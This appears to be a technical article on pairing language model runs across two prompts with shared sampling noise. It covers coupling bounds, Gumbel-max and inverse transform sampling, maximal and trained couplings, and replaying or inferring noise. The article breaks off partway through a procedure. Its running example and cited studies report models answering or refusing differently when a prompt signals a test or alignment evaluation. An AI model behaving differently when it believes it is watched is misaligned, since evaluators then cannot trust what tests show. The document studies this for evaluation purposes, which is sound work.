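# Pairing language model outputs across prompts with shared sampling noise

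## What separate samples show and what they leave unknown

Shared-noise sampling is a method for comparing how a language model behaves under two prompts. A language model is a program that continues text, and it picks each piece partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the prompt stays the same. A researcher who changes the prompt and gets a different answer cannot tell from those two runs whether the prompt or chance made the difference. Researchers usually run the model many times under each prompt and compare how often something happens. Shared-noise sampling instead uses the same random numbers for both prompts, so that every run under one prompt has a counterpart under the other. Pairing the runs can make the comparison more precise. It also seems to show whether a particular run would have gone differently under the other prompt, which rates cannot show. But that result depends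 partly on the model and partly on how the researcher shares the random numbers, and the two influences are easy to confuse.

### How a model draws its answer

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a loop with two components. A neural network takes the prompt and any output so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The loop repeats with the longer text until the sampler draws a special token that ends the output.

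Suppose a model is asked for its favourite colour and has written "My favourite colour is". It gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, "purple" 0.3 and "green" 0.2, so about half of all runs continue with "blue". Those runs will tend to differ from the "purple" runs throughout the rest of the answer, because the network computes its next probabilities from text that includes the chosen colour.

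In principle, the network involves no chance, since the same text always yields the same probabilities. The sampler introduces chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely token, so the sampler almost always picks it. Running every model at zero temperature would remove the randomness, but it would also change the system under study, and Chatzi and colleagues point to evidence that models perform worse when they choose tokens deterministically.

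The sampler gets its random numbers from a generator, a deterministic program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same stream. These numbers are the sampling noise. Together with the token probabilities, they determine which token the sampler picks.

Reusing a seed, however, does not always reuse the noise. Chatzi and colleagues note that one seed is not enough to reproduce the sampler's behaviour after an edit to the text, because the two inputs differ in length. Servers also add variation. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that when four agents were rerun on servers that process requests in batches, 1.4–6.3% of the verdicts changed with the same seed and 6.7–15.1% changed with a different seed. The arithmetic below ignores these problems and assumes that the sampling noise is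 the only source of chance.

### Thirty per cent against twenty

Suppose an evaluator scores a behaviour, such as refusing a request, as present or absent under two conditions. Condition A is a prompt that contains the words "this is a test", and condition B is the same prompt without them. An episode is one complete run of the model under one condition, from the prompt to the last token or action. With independent sampling, where every episode gets fresh noise, the behaviour occurs in 30% of episodes under A and 20% under B. The evaluator has run enough episodes that the error in these rates is negligible. The average effect of the test wording is then 10 percentage points.

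The numbers in the running example are invented, but the design is common. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, in 32 scenarios with ten repetitions each. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the mean from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models moved in the same direction. This is a change in an average score, while the running example has a change in the share of episodes. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares refusal rates with and without added notes in the prompt, across four models and six languages. The most explicit note announces a formal safety evaluation. On a smaller scale, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) draws ten answers to a question with a cue in the prompt and ten without it, and counts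 how often each set agrees with the cue.

In such designs, the third answer with the cue is not linked to the third answer without it. This is not a problem for estimating the average effect, but it is a problem for determining whether the test wording caused the model to refuse in a particular episode under A.

### The table behind the two rates

Imagine that every episode under A did have a counterpart under B. Each pair would then fall into one of four cells, according to whether the behaviour occurs under both conditions, under A only, under B only, or under neither. Write x for the share of pairs with the behaviour under A only. The two known rates determine the rest:

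| | Behaviour under B | No behaviour under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour under A** | 30% − x | x | 30% |
| **No behaviour under A** | x − 10% | 80% − x | 70% |
| **Total** | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The totals along the edges are the marginal distributions, which show how often each outcome occurs under one condition alone. The four inner cells are the joint distribution, which shows how often each pair of outcomes occurs. A coupling is a rule for filling in the inner cells without changing the totals.

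Independent samples supply only the totals. As Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, there are four unknown cells but only three equations, one for each rate and one that makes the cells sum to 100%. One more number, such as x, is needed to determine all four cells.

No cell can be negative, which limits the values x can take. For the top-left cell, x must be at most 30%, and for the cell below it, x must be at least 10%. For the bottom-right cell, x must be at most 80%, which the 30% limit already ensures. So the share of episodes with the behaviour under A only is between 10% and 30%.

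The same steps work for any two rates. Let pA and pB be the rates under the two conditions. The cells are then x for A only, pA − x for both, pB − pA + x for B only and 1 − pB − x for neither. Requiring each of them to be zero or more gives

max(0, pA − pB) ≤ x ≤ min(pA, 1 − pB).

Statisticians know these limits as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, which means that a legitimate table exists at each end and the two rates alone cannot support a narrower range. Here are both ends for the running example, with the table for pairs matched at random between them:

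| Share of pairs | Fewest changes | Random matching | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under A only | 10% | 24% | 30% |
| Behaviour under B only | 0% | 14% | 20% |
| Behaviour under both | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Behaviour under neither | 70% | 56% | 50% |
| Pairs that differ | 10% | 38% | 50% |

In the left column, the test wording adds the behaviour in some pairs and never removes it. In the right column, it adds the behaviour in 30% of pairs and removes it in another 20%, so half of all pairs are flips, pairs in which the behaviour occurs under one condition but not the other. The average effect is 10 points in both columns.

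A few lines of code can produce either extreme. Suppose the model's whole answer is a single yes-or-no token, and the noise is one number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One sampler produces the behaviour under A when u is below 0.3 and under B when u is below 0.2. Running both conditions on the same u yields the left column. A second sampler keeps the rule for A but produces the behaviour under B when u is above 0.8, which yields the right column. Separate samples give rates of 30% and 20% for both samplers, however many samples are drawn. The second sampler looks odd, and there may be good reasons to prefer the first, but the rates alone give no basis for choosing between them.

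The result extends beyond yes-or-no outcomes to scores such as Chupilkin's. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates Fréchet's 1951 theorem, which bounds the joint distributions that two given marginal distributions allow. At one extreme, outcomes are paired by rank, highest with highest, and at the other they are paired in reverse, highest with lowest. Chupilkin's mean score fell by 13.43 points, but how many individual answers would have scored lower, and whether some would have scored higher, cannot be determined from that figure alone.

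The same problem arose earlier in medicine and online commerce. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) considers a trial of two versions of a website in which half the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and lost the other half, so the formula above gives a range from 0% to 50%. Kallus proves that even infinite data would not determine which happened, except when the outcome under one of the conditions is certain. In the running example, if the behaviour never occurred under B, both limits would equal 30%, because every episode with the behaviour under A would count as a change.

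In an example from Wu and colleagues, a drug saves 80% of patients in one group and kills the other 20%. In a second group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect on survival is 60 percentage points in both groups. If half of the unaffected patients in the second group would survive with or without the drug and the other half would die either way, then survival in both groups is 80% with the drug and 20% without it. A randomised trial would therefore give the same results for both groups, even though the drug kills a fifth of the patients in the first and none in the second.

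Narrowing the range requires information beyond the two rates. Rates for each task can help, because computing bounds for each prompt and then averaging them often gives a tighter range. An assumption can also determine x exactly. Under monotonicity, changes run in only one direction, so the "B only" cell is zero and x is exactly 10%. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe assumptions of this kind as plausible but untestable. Wu and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, that the correlation between the two outcomes lies within a given range, and show that for yes-or-no outcomes the correlation and the two rates together determine the whole table. In the running example, the correlation can be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.76.

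### Which quantities depend on the coupling

The average effect is 10% whatever the value of x, because it equals the "A only" share minus the "B only" share, or x − (x − 10%). More generally, the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages, however the outputs are paired. Any quantity computed from the two marginal distributions alone is the same under every coupling. These quantities include the two rates, their difference and their ratio, and for scores, the mean and spread under each condition.

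Separate samples do not fully determine quantities that depend on the joint distribution, such as the share of flips, the correlation between paired outcomes, and the share of episodes in which the test wording suppresses the behaviour. That last share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, even though the wording raises the rate overall. A value for any of these quantities means little unless the reader knows which coupling produced it.

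Separate samples also can't settle claims about a single episode. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as how likely it is that an effect would have been absent without its cause, given that both occurred. This question arises when epidemiologists attribute a case of disease to an exposure and when courts assign liability. In the running example, the cause is the test wording and the effect is the behaviour. Among episodes under A that show the behaviour, the share that would lack it under B is x divided by 30%. Since x runs from 10% to 30%, the probability of necessity runs from one third to 1. Given only the rates, someone who claims that one such episode would have gone differently without the test wording could be right anywhere from a third of the time to every time.

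### Structural causal models and the three steps

Getting a single answer requires specifying how chance enters the model. A structural causal model does this by making each variable a fixed function of its causes and a noise term. Only the noise terms are random, and together with the functions they determine every variable. An intervention replaces one of the functions, or sets a variable to a chosen value, without changing the noise.

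Chatzi and colleagues write a language model in this form with two functions. The first turns the text so far into token probabilities, and the network's architecture and parameters determine it completely. The second turns those probabilities and a noise value into a token. Many different second functions reproduce the same probabilities, so someone who sees only the probabilities has to assume which one the sampler uses.

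With both functions in place, a counterfactual takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) spells this out for one token: from the prompt and the token that came out, work out which noise values could have produced it, and with what probability.
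2. Change the prompt.
3. Rerun the model with the noise from the first step.

Applying the steps to the two yes-or-no samplers gives different answers, even though the model's probabilities and the observed episode are the same for both. Suppose an episode under A showed the behaviour. Under either sampler, u must have been below 0.3, and every value in that range is equally likely. Under B, with the same u, the first sampler produces the behaviour when u is below 0.2, so the behaviour persists with probability two thirds. The second sampler produces it only when u is above 0.8, so it always disappears.

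An intervention sets the prompt to B and draws fresh noise. It produces the behaviour 20% of the time regardless of what happened under A, so it would have given neither answer. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) places interventions and counterfactuals on different levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Association, the lowest level, concerns patterns in data from a system nobody has changed. Intervention concerns what happens after someone changes the system, and it yields new observations that are not tied to earlier ones. Counterfactuals start from a particular outcome and concern what would have happened at that moment had the system been different. Two structural causal models can agree on every intervention and still disagree on counterfactuals, as the two samplers do.

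Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging counterfactual outcomes over all observed episodes gives the ordinary average under the new condition. With the first sampler, two thirds of the 30% of episodes that showed the behaviour keep it and no others gain it, which makes 20%. With the second sampler, all of them lose it and two sevenths of the remaining 70% gain it, which also makes 20%. Different couplings therefore divide the same average effect differently among episodes.

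Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the contrast between the levels with the question about a favourite colour. The model originally answered "blue" and added that it is the colour of the sea. When they replaced "blue" with "purple" and drew fresh noise, the model went on to thank the user for asking. When they kept the original noise, it went on to say that purple is the colour of lavender. This last version reads like the original answer with one thing changed. That resemblance is much of the method's appeal, but it is partly a product of the sampler they chose.

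Papers sometimes use "counterfactual" more loosely than these definitions do. *Would this change your answer?* calls its comparisons "counterfactual experiments", although comparing ten answers with a cue to ten without it measures the effect of an intervention. Oberst and Sontag remark that researchers in causal inference and machine learning often use the word this way. This is harmless when the conclusion is about rates, but it misleads when a reader assumes that a difference in rates shows whether the cue changed a particular answer.

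No one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher who controls a language model's sampler can run both conditions on the same noise and observe both outputs. The researcher can then fill in the table of pairs from these observations. However, the table can depend on which sampler the researcher chose, even among samplers with the same token probabilities.

### Where the method comes from

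Shared noise was first used to make comparisons more precise. Simulation researchers comparing two designs, such as two ways of running a queue, give both the same random numbers so that a lucky stretch benefits both. They call this common random numbers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) analyses a modern version in an economic simulation with many learning agents, and finds that it reduces variance whenever outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated. Oberst and Sontag used pairing to study individual cases in decision processes, where a policy chooses actions step by step and chance determines what follows. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and asked how each case would have gone under a different treatment policy, using the Gumbel-max rule, a particular way of turning noise into a choice. In about 10% of cases the patient had died but, according to their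 model, would most likely have lived under the other policy. One such case revealed an error in the model, which predicted a quick discharge after the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. In 2024 two groups independently applied the idea to language models. Chatzi and colleagues reused the noise from the original run, while Ravfogel and colleagues inferred it from finished text. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) then compared different models under the same source of randomness, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used recorded noise to generate alternative versions of student writing. *Cord* (2026), which concerns language models that fill in masked tokens, shares token-sampling noise for the original purpose of reducing variance and still calls it common random numbers.

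## Choosing how the two runs share noise

Many sampling rules give the same token probabilities but pair the outputs under A and B differently. An evaluator has to choose one, and the rules are easiest to compare for a single token.

Suppose a model must answer with a rating of 1, 2 or 3. The ratings have probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under condition A and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under condition B. With independent sampling, the two runs give the same rating with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.29. Shared noise can raise this to 0.7, but some ways of sharing the noise hardly raise it.

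### Gumbel-max sampling

Both groups that applied shared noise to language models in 2024 used Gumbel-max sampling. The name comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high values. The sampler picks a token in three steps:

1. For each token i in the vocabulary, draw a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and convert it into a Gumbel number, g_i = −ln(−ln u_i).
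2. Add g_i to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Pick the token with the largest sum.

The run under the other condition keeps the same Gumbel numbers and adds them to its own log-probabilities. The probabilities need not even sum to one, because rescaling them all adds the same constant to every sum and leaves the winner unchanged. Here is one draw for the rating example:

| Rating | u | g | Sum under A (ln p + g) | Sum under B (ln q + g) |
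|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.672 | **−0.021** | −0.938 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.186 | −1.390 | −1.390 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.367 | −1.243 | **−0.327** |

The model answers 1 under A, where rating 1 leads rating 3 by 1.22, and answers 3 under B. Moving to B lowers the log-probability of a 1 by ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 and raises that of a 3 by the same amount. The total shift of 1.83 is larger than the lead, so the answer changes. If u for rating 1 had been 0.90 instead of 0.60, its Gumbel number would have been 2.250 and its lead 2.80, and the model would have answered 1 under both conditions. The noise determines how large the winning token's lead is, and a smaller lead takes a smaller change in the probabilities to overturn.

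To see why the rule reproduces the model's probabilities, let E_i = −ln u_i. This is an exponential random number, like the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. The sum ln p_i + g_i equals −ln(E_i/p_i), so the token with the largest sum has the smallest E_i/p_i. Sampling therefore amounts to a race in which token i arrives at time E_i/p_i, and more likely tokens tend to arrive sooner. In the draw above, the arrival times are 1.02, 4.01 and 3.47 under A, and 2.55, 4.01 and 1.39 under B.

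The chance that token i has not arrived by time t is e^(−p_i t). For token i to win at time t, it must arrive then and every other token must still be on its way. Adding up over all times gives

P(i wins) = ∫ p_i e^(−p_i t) × ∏_{j≠i} e^(−p_j t) dt = p_i ∫ e^(−t) dt = p_i,

where the product simplifies because the probabilities sum to one. The same argument with q in place of p covers condition B, so sharing the noise leaves both marginal distributions as they were.

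### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose Gumbel-max because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose the run under A produced token i, and let j be any other token. Stability requires that

if q_i/p_i ≥ q_j/p_j, the run under B with the same noise does not produce j.

In words, j can replace i only if the change of prompt multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. The proof for Gumbel-max is short. If the sampler picks i under A and j under B, then

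ln p_i + g_i > ln p_j + g_j, and
ln q_j + g_j > ln q_i + g_i.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the Gumbel numbers, which are the same in both runs. What remains is ln p_i + ln q_j > ln p_j + ln q_i, or q_j/p_j > q_i/p_i. So a switch from i to j can occur only when j's factor is the larger one. (Ties have probability zero.)

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the condition with a vocabulary of two tokens, "A" and "B". An edit to the text raises the probability of "A" from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of "B" from 0.4 to 0.3. If the original run produced "A", the replay must also produce "A", because the edit multiplied the probability of "A" by 1.17 and that of "B" by 0.75. If the original run produced "B", the replay switches to "A" a quarter of the time, because 0.1 of the original 0.4 probability of "B" must move to "A". With fresh noise, an observed "A" would become "B" 30% of the time,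 even though the edit made "B" less likely.

When there are only two possible tokens, stability implies monotonicity, which determines the whole table of pairs. If a single yes-or-no token decided the behaviour in the 30% against 20% example, Gumbel-max would give the table with the fewest changes.

With three or more tokens, stability still rules out some switches but no longer determines how often the others occur. In the rating example, the factors are 0.4 for a 1, 1 for a 2 and 2.5 for a 3, so the rating cannot fall from A to B. A 3 under A therefore stays a 3 under B. A 2 under A can stay a 2 or become a 3, and stability alone does not determine how often each happens.

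### How often Gumbel-max picks the same token twice

The race gives an exact figure. Both runs pick token i when it arrives first under A and under B, which means that for every other token j,

E_i/p_i < E_j/p_j and E_i/q_i < E_j/q_j.

Write m_j for the larger of p_j/p_i and q_j/q_i. The two conditions then reduce to one, E_i < E_j/m_j. This is another race, in which token i runs at rate 1 and each rival j at rate m_j. Token i wins it with probability 1 divided by the sum of all the rates. Since p_i/p_i = 1, token i's own rate fits the same pattern, and

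P(both runs pick i) = 1 / Σ_j max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i).

Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove this formula, which holds for any token that both conditions can produce. For the three ratings it gives:

- rating 1: 1 / (1 + 1.5 + 2.5) = 0.200
- rating 2: 1 / (1.667 + 1 + 1.667) = 0.231
- rating 3: 1 / (2.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.200

The two runs agree with probability 0.631, more than twice the figure for independent noise. Because stability sets three of the other cells to zero, the known totals determine the rest of the table:

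| | 1 under B | 2 under B | 3 under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 under A** | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.231 | 0.5 |
| **2 under A** | 0 | 0.231 | 0.069 | 0.3 |
| **3 under A** | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, 23% of the 2s under A become 3s under B, even though a 2 is equally likely under both conditions. Condition B speeds up rating 3, which overtakes rating 2 in some draws. It also slows down rating 1, so rating 2 wins some draws that it lost under A. These gains and losses cancel, so the overall probability of a 2 stays the same.

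### Inverse transform sampling

Inverse transform sampling needs only one random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for each generated token. The sampler lays the probabilities of all possible tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in a fixed order, and picks the token whose stretch contains u. Each token's stretch is as long as its probability, so the marginal distributions are again correct.

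With the order 1-2-3, rating 1 covers the interval from 0 to 0.5 under condition A, rating 2 covers 0.5 to 0.8, and rating 3 covers the rest. Under B, the boundaries are at 0.2 and 0.5. The intervals for rating 1 overlap by 0.2, as do those for rating 3, while those for rating 2 only touch at 0.5. The two runs therefore agree with probability 0.4, and every 2 under A becomes a 3 under B.

With the order 2-1-3, rating 2 occupies the interval from 0 to 0.3 under both conditions, so any random number that gives a 2 under one condition also gives a 2 under the other. The overlaps for ratings 2, 1 and 3 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and agreement rises to 0.7. With the same model, prompts and random numbers, the four orders that put rating 2 at one end give 0.7, and the two that put it in the middle give 0.4.

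The order of the outcomes can also break counterfactual stability. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) under one action and (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) under another. Suppose outcome 2 occurred under the first action. In the order 1-2-3-4, u must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and every value in that range gives outcome 3 under the second action. So outcome 3 always replaces outcome 2, although outcome 3 became less likely and outcome 2 did not. If the last two outcomes swap places, outcome 4 always replaces outcome 2 instead. Under Gumbel-max, by the agreement formula, outcome 2 would stay 77% of the time and become outcome 4 otherwise.

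Both runs must also list the tokens in the same order. A sampler that sorts tokens from most to least likely does not guarantee this. It would put the ratings in the order 1-2-3 under A and 3-2-1 under B. The stretches would then match only for rating 2, and agreement would fall to 0.3, hardly better than with independent noise. The sampler in the 30% against 20% example also changes the order, listing the behaviour first under one condition and last under the other.

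### The maximal coupling

An evaluator who wants the two runs to agree as often as possible can build the coupling with that aim. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Draw a token a from the probabilities under A.
2. Keep a as the token under B with probability q_a/p_a, or with certainty if a is at least as likely under B as under A.
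3. If B does not keep a, draw its token from those that are more likely under B than under A, each in proportion to its increase.

In the rating example, B keeps every 2 and 3. It keeps 40% of the 1s and turns the rest into 3s, because 3 is the only rating whose probability increased. B therefore gives a 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, a 2 with probability 0.3, and a 3 with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which matches its own distribution.

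Agreement is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, and no coupling can do better. The probability that both runs pick token i is at most the smaller of p_i and q_i, so the maximum agreement is the sum of these smaller values. This sum equals 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which here is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

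The maximal coupling also satisfies the stability condition, since it replaces a token only if its probability fell, and only with a token whose probability rose. Inverse transform sampling with the order 1-2-3 satisfies it too in the rating example, where every change is from a 1 to a 2 or from a 2 to a 3. Three couplings that agree with probability 0.4, 0.63 and 0.7 therefore all satisfy stability for this pair of distributions. An evaluator who wants frequent agreement needs a reason besides stability to prefer one of them.

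### Why no single rule is always maximal

Step 2 of the maximal coupling uses the probabilities from both conditions. With Gumbel-max or inverse transform sampling, each run needs only its own probabilities and the shared random numbers. Computer scientists study this second arrangement as correlated sampling. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which two players see the same random numbers, but each knows only their own distribution, and they try to draw the same item without communicating.

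Shared noise cannot always achieve the maximum probability of agreement for every pair of distributions. Daliri and colleagues show this with three distributions over three tokens: (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Any two of them have a total variation distance of 0.5, so a maximal coupling of those two would agree half the time. But if all three are sampled with the same noise, they can never all produce the same token, because each token is impossible under one of the distributions. At most one of the three pairs can match in any draw, so the three agreement probabilities sum to at most 1, and at least one of them is no higher than one third. Lorberbom and colleagues use the same distributions to prove that no shared-noise rule is maximal for every pair.

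If the distance between the two distributions is δ, an existing protocol keeps the probability that the players disagree to at most 2δ/(1 + δ). Bavarian and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee a lower probability across all pairs at that distance. For the ratings, δ is 0.3, so the protocol guarantees a probability of agreement of about 0.54.

Gumbel-max meets this guarantee and often exceeds it. Daliri and colleagues compare it with an older rule, weighted MinHash, which can be pictured with darts. Each token has a column of height 1, and both runs use the same sequence of darts, which land at random across the columns. Each run picks the token whose column holds the first dart to land below that token's probability. Gumbel-max never agrees less often than this rule. Both agree with probability 0.631 in the rating example, but for the distributions (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), Gumbel-max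 reaches the maximum of 2/3 and weighted MinHash only 7/12. With two tokens, Gumbel-max always reaches the maximum, and Lorberbom and colleagues prove that the maximum is never more than twice what Gumbel-max achieves.

Daliri and colleagues also tested next-token distributions from two Gemma models, with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters. They generated 32 tokens for each query and drew 20,000 pairs of samples at every position. Gumbel-max often came close to the maximum possible match rate, which suggests that it loses little on the kinds of distributions language models produce. Because the experiment compared two models rather than two prompts, it doesn't show how far apart the distributions for a given pair of prompts would be.

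The maximal coupling also has a practical drawback in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or replaces them to save time. The standard method uses the maximal coupling, so the large model's text depends on which small model drafted it, even with the random seed fixed. When Daliri and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently, its answer changed with the drafter under the maximal coupling but stayed the same under Gumbel-max.

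Under the maximal coupling, the output for prompt B depends on both the noise and the prompt B is paired with. If an evaluator replaces prompt A with a third prompt, the output for B can change even when the noise stays the same. Under Gumbel-max, each prompt has one output for each set of noise values, so an evaluator can use one draw of noise to pair any number of prompts.

### Couplings trained to reduce variance

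Frequent agreement is not always what an evaluator needs. Suppose the aim is to estimate how much the mean rating rises from A to B. The mean is 1.7 under A and 2.3 under B, so the average difference is 0.6 under every coupling. The spread of the differences within pairs varies, however, and the smaller it is, the fewer pairs the evaluator needs:

| Coupling | Probability of agreement | Variance of the difference |
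|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Inverse transform, order 1-2-3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Inverse transform, order 2-1-3 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Maximal coupling | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The shared-noise rule with the least agreement has the lowest variance. Under inverse transform sampling with the order 1-2-3, 60% of pairs differ, always by exactly one point. The maximal coupling leaves 70% of pairs unchanged and moves the other 30% by two points, so the average difference is the same but is spread less evenly across pairs. Inverse transform sampling gives the lowest variance any coupling can achieve when the score rises steadily along the token order, but this is not guaranteed when the score moves up and down along the order.

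Lorberbom and colleagues therefore optimise the coupling. They choose a loss, such as the squared difference between the two scores, and a set of distribution pairs. They then train a neural network to find a coupling with a low average loss on those pairs. The network's design keeps both marginal distributions exactly right.

The main design, Gadget 2, first uses shared noise to pick one of several equally likely groups, without looking at the token probabilities. A network then converts the token probabilities into a separate set of probabilities for each group, and Gumbel-max picks a token using the chosen group's set. These sets must average to the original probabilities across the groups. Because both runs get the same group, training can make each group favour tokens with similar scores under A and B.

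To see how this can help, suppose there are ten groups in the rating example. Under A, the network could assign rating 1 to groups 1–5, rating 2 to groups 6–8 and rating 3 to groups 9–10. Under B, it could assign rating 1 to groups 1–2, rating 2 to groups 3–5 and rating 3 to groups 6–10. Every rating keeps its probability, and the pairs match those of inverse transform sampling with the order 1-2-3. With only one group, Gadget 2 is Gumbel-max.

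Gadget 1, a simpler design, draws a square grid of Gumbel numbers and swaps its rows and columns for the second run. The two runs therefore use the noise differently, so the design is not a single rule that applies to every prompt. Lorberbom and colleagues train both designs by replacing the choice of the largest sum with a smooth approximation, because a choice that jumps from one token to another provides no gradient for training.

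They compared the variance of the score difference in small artificial problems:

| Coupling | Score equals the outcome's number | Score rises in random steps | Score moves up and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 16.51 | 2.73 | 0.83 |
| Gumbel-max | 14.02 | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| Inverse transform | 8.14 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Gadget 1 | 14.05 | 1.42 | 0.26 |
| Gadget 2 | 8.76 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Best coupling for each pair | 8.14 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

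Inverse transform sampling matches the best possible coupling in the first two settings, so a trained coupling cannot improve on it there. In the third, it does no better than independent noise, while both trained couplings have at most about half the variance of Gumbel-max. Both also do better than the fixed rules on single steps of the simulated sepsis treatment that Oberst and Sontag used.

The same method can be trained for agreement instead of low variance. When Lorberbom and colleagues trained Gadget 2 on distributions close to one particular pair, it became nearly maximal for that pair. As they widened the range of training distributions, its agreement fell towards that of Gumbel-max, as expected from the proof that no rule is maximal for every pair.

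None of these experiments involved a language model. The sepsis problem had 146 possible states, while a language model's vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Training also requires a score for every outcome of a single step, but an evaluator usually scores a whole episode, so a single token may have no score of its own.

### Matching the coupling to the purpose

Gumbel-max is the most practical default for free text. It doesn't require the tokens to have an order, and they have no natural one. It can pair any number of prompts using one draw of noise, and it usually keeps the outputs close. Chatzi and colleagues found that outputs generated with the original noise resembled the original text more than outputs generated with fresh noise did. The drawback is that Gumbel-max needs one random number for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

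Inverse transform sampling suits answers that have an order, such as ratings on a scale, when the evaluator wants a precise estimate of the average change. The evaluator should order the tokens by score and use the same order under both conditions. For other answers the order is arbitrary, but it can still determine which token replaces an observed one.

The maximal coupling is useful when an evaluator has exactly two conditions and wants to know the smallest share of single-token answers that must change between them. In the rating example, the two sets of probabilities alone determine that at least 30% of answers must differ under any coupling. A trained coupling makes sense when each outcome has a clear score and the same kind of comparison will recur often enough to justify the training.

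These are reasons of convenience, precision or intuition, and Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can confirm or reject the choice of coupling. An evaluator who tries several couplings before picking one could report that 40% or 70% of ratings stay the same, for the same model and the same two prompts, just by changing the order in which the sampler lists the tokens. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the rule before the runs and publishing it with any result about pairs.

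## Recording the noise, or inferring it from a finished output

An evaluator needs the sampling noise from an episode to replay it under the other prompt. An evaluator who runs the sampler can save the noise during the episode, but one who has only the finished text must work out which noise values could have produced it and draw from those. Saved noise gives a single output under the other prompt, while inferred noise gives a range of possible outputs with different probabilities. Both methods below use Gumbel-max sampling.

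### Saving the generator's state

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Gumbel-max uses 50 million random numbers to generate a 500-token answer. Chatzi and colleagues avoid storing them by saving the state of the random number generator at each step. The state is a short list of integers that determines which numbers the generator produces next. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the state has 16 integers, so they store only 8,000 integers for the same answer.

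Their replay procedure, Algorithm 1, takes the saved states, the original output and an edited version of the text up to some position. It then continues from the edited text:

1. Restore the generator to the state saved for the next position, and regenerate the Gumbel numbers.
2. Run the network on the edited text so far to get new token probabilities.
3. Add the Gumbel numbers to the log-probabilities and append the token with the largest sum.
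4. Repeat until the model produces the end token or reaches the maximum length.

When comparing two prompts, the procedure replaces the prompt itself, so it has to regenerate the whole answer, which takes about as much compute as ordinary generation. The replay draws no new random numbers, so it has only one possible output, provided the network computes the same probabilities each time. A simple test of the setup is to replay condition A with its own noise, which should return the original text.

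A replay can run longer than the original episode, so the evaluator also needs noise for positions the original never reached. Algorithm 1 assumes a saved state for every position up to the maximum length. With some software, saving a seed is enough, as long as the positions in the two runs match. For example, the sampler code in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, computes the noise at each step from a seed and the token's position.

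### Working backwards from the text

Often nobody saved the random number generator's state, but the evaluator still has the text and can run the model. Ravfogel and colleagues developed hindsight Gumbel sampling for this case. It needs the model's logits, the raw scores the network produces for all tokens before converting them into probabilities. A token's logit is its log-probability plus a constant shared by all tokens.

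Write ℓ_v for the logit of token v at one position, and w for the token that appears there in the text. Gumbel(μ) means a standard Gumbel number plus μ. The method has three steps:

1. Draw the winning token's total score: y_w ~ Gumbel(ln Σ_v e^(ℓ_v)).
2. For every other token v, draw a total score from Gumbel(ℓ_v), restricted to values below y_w.
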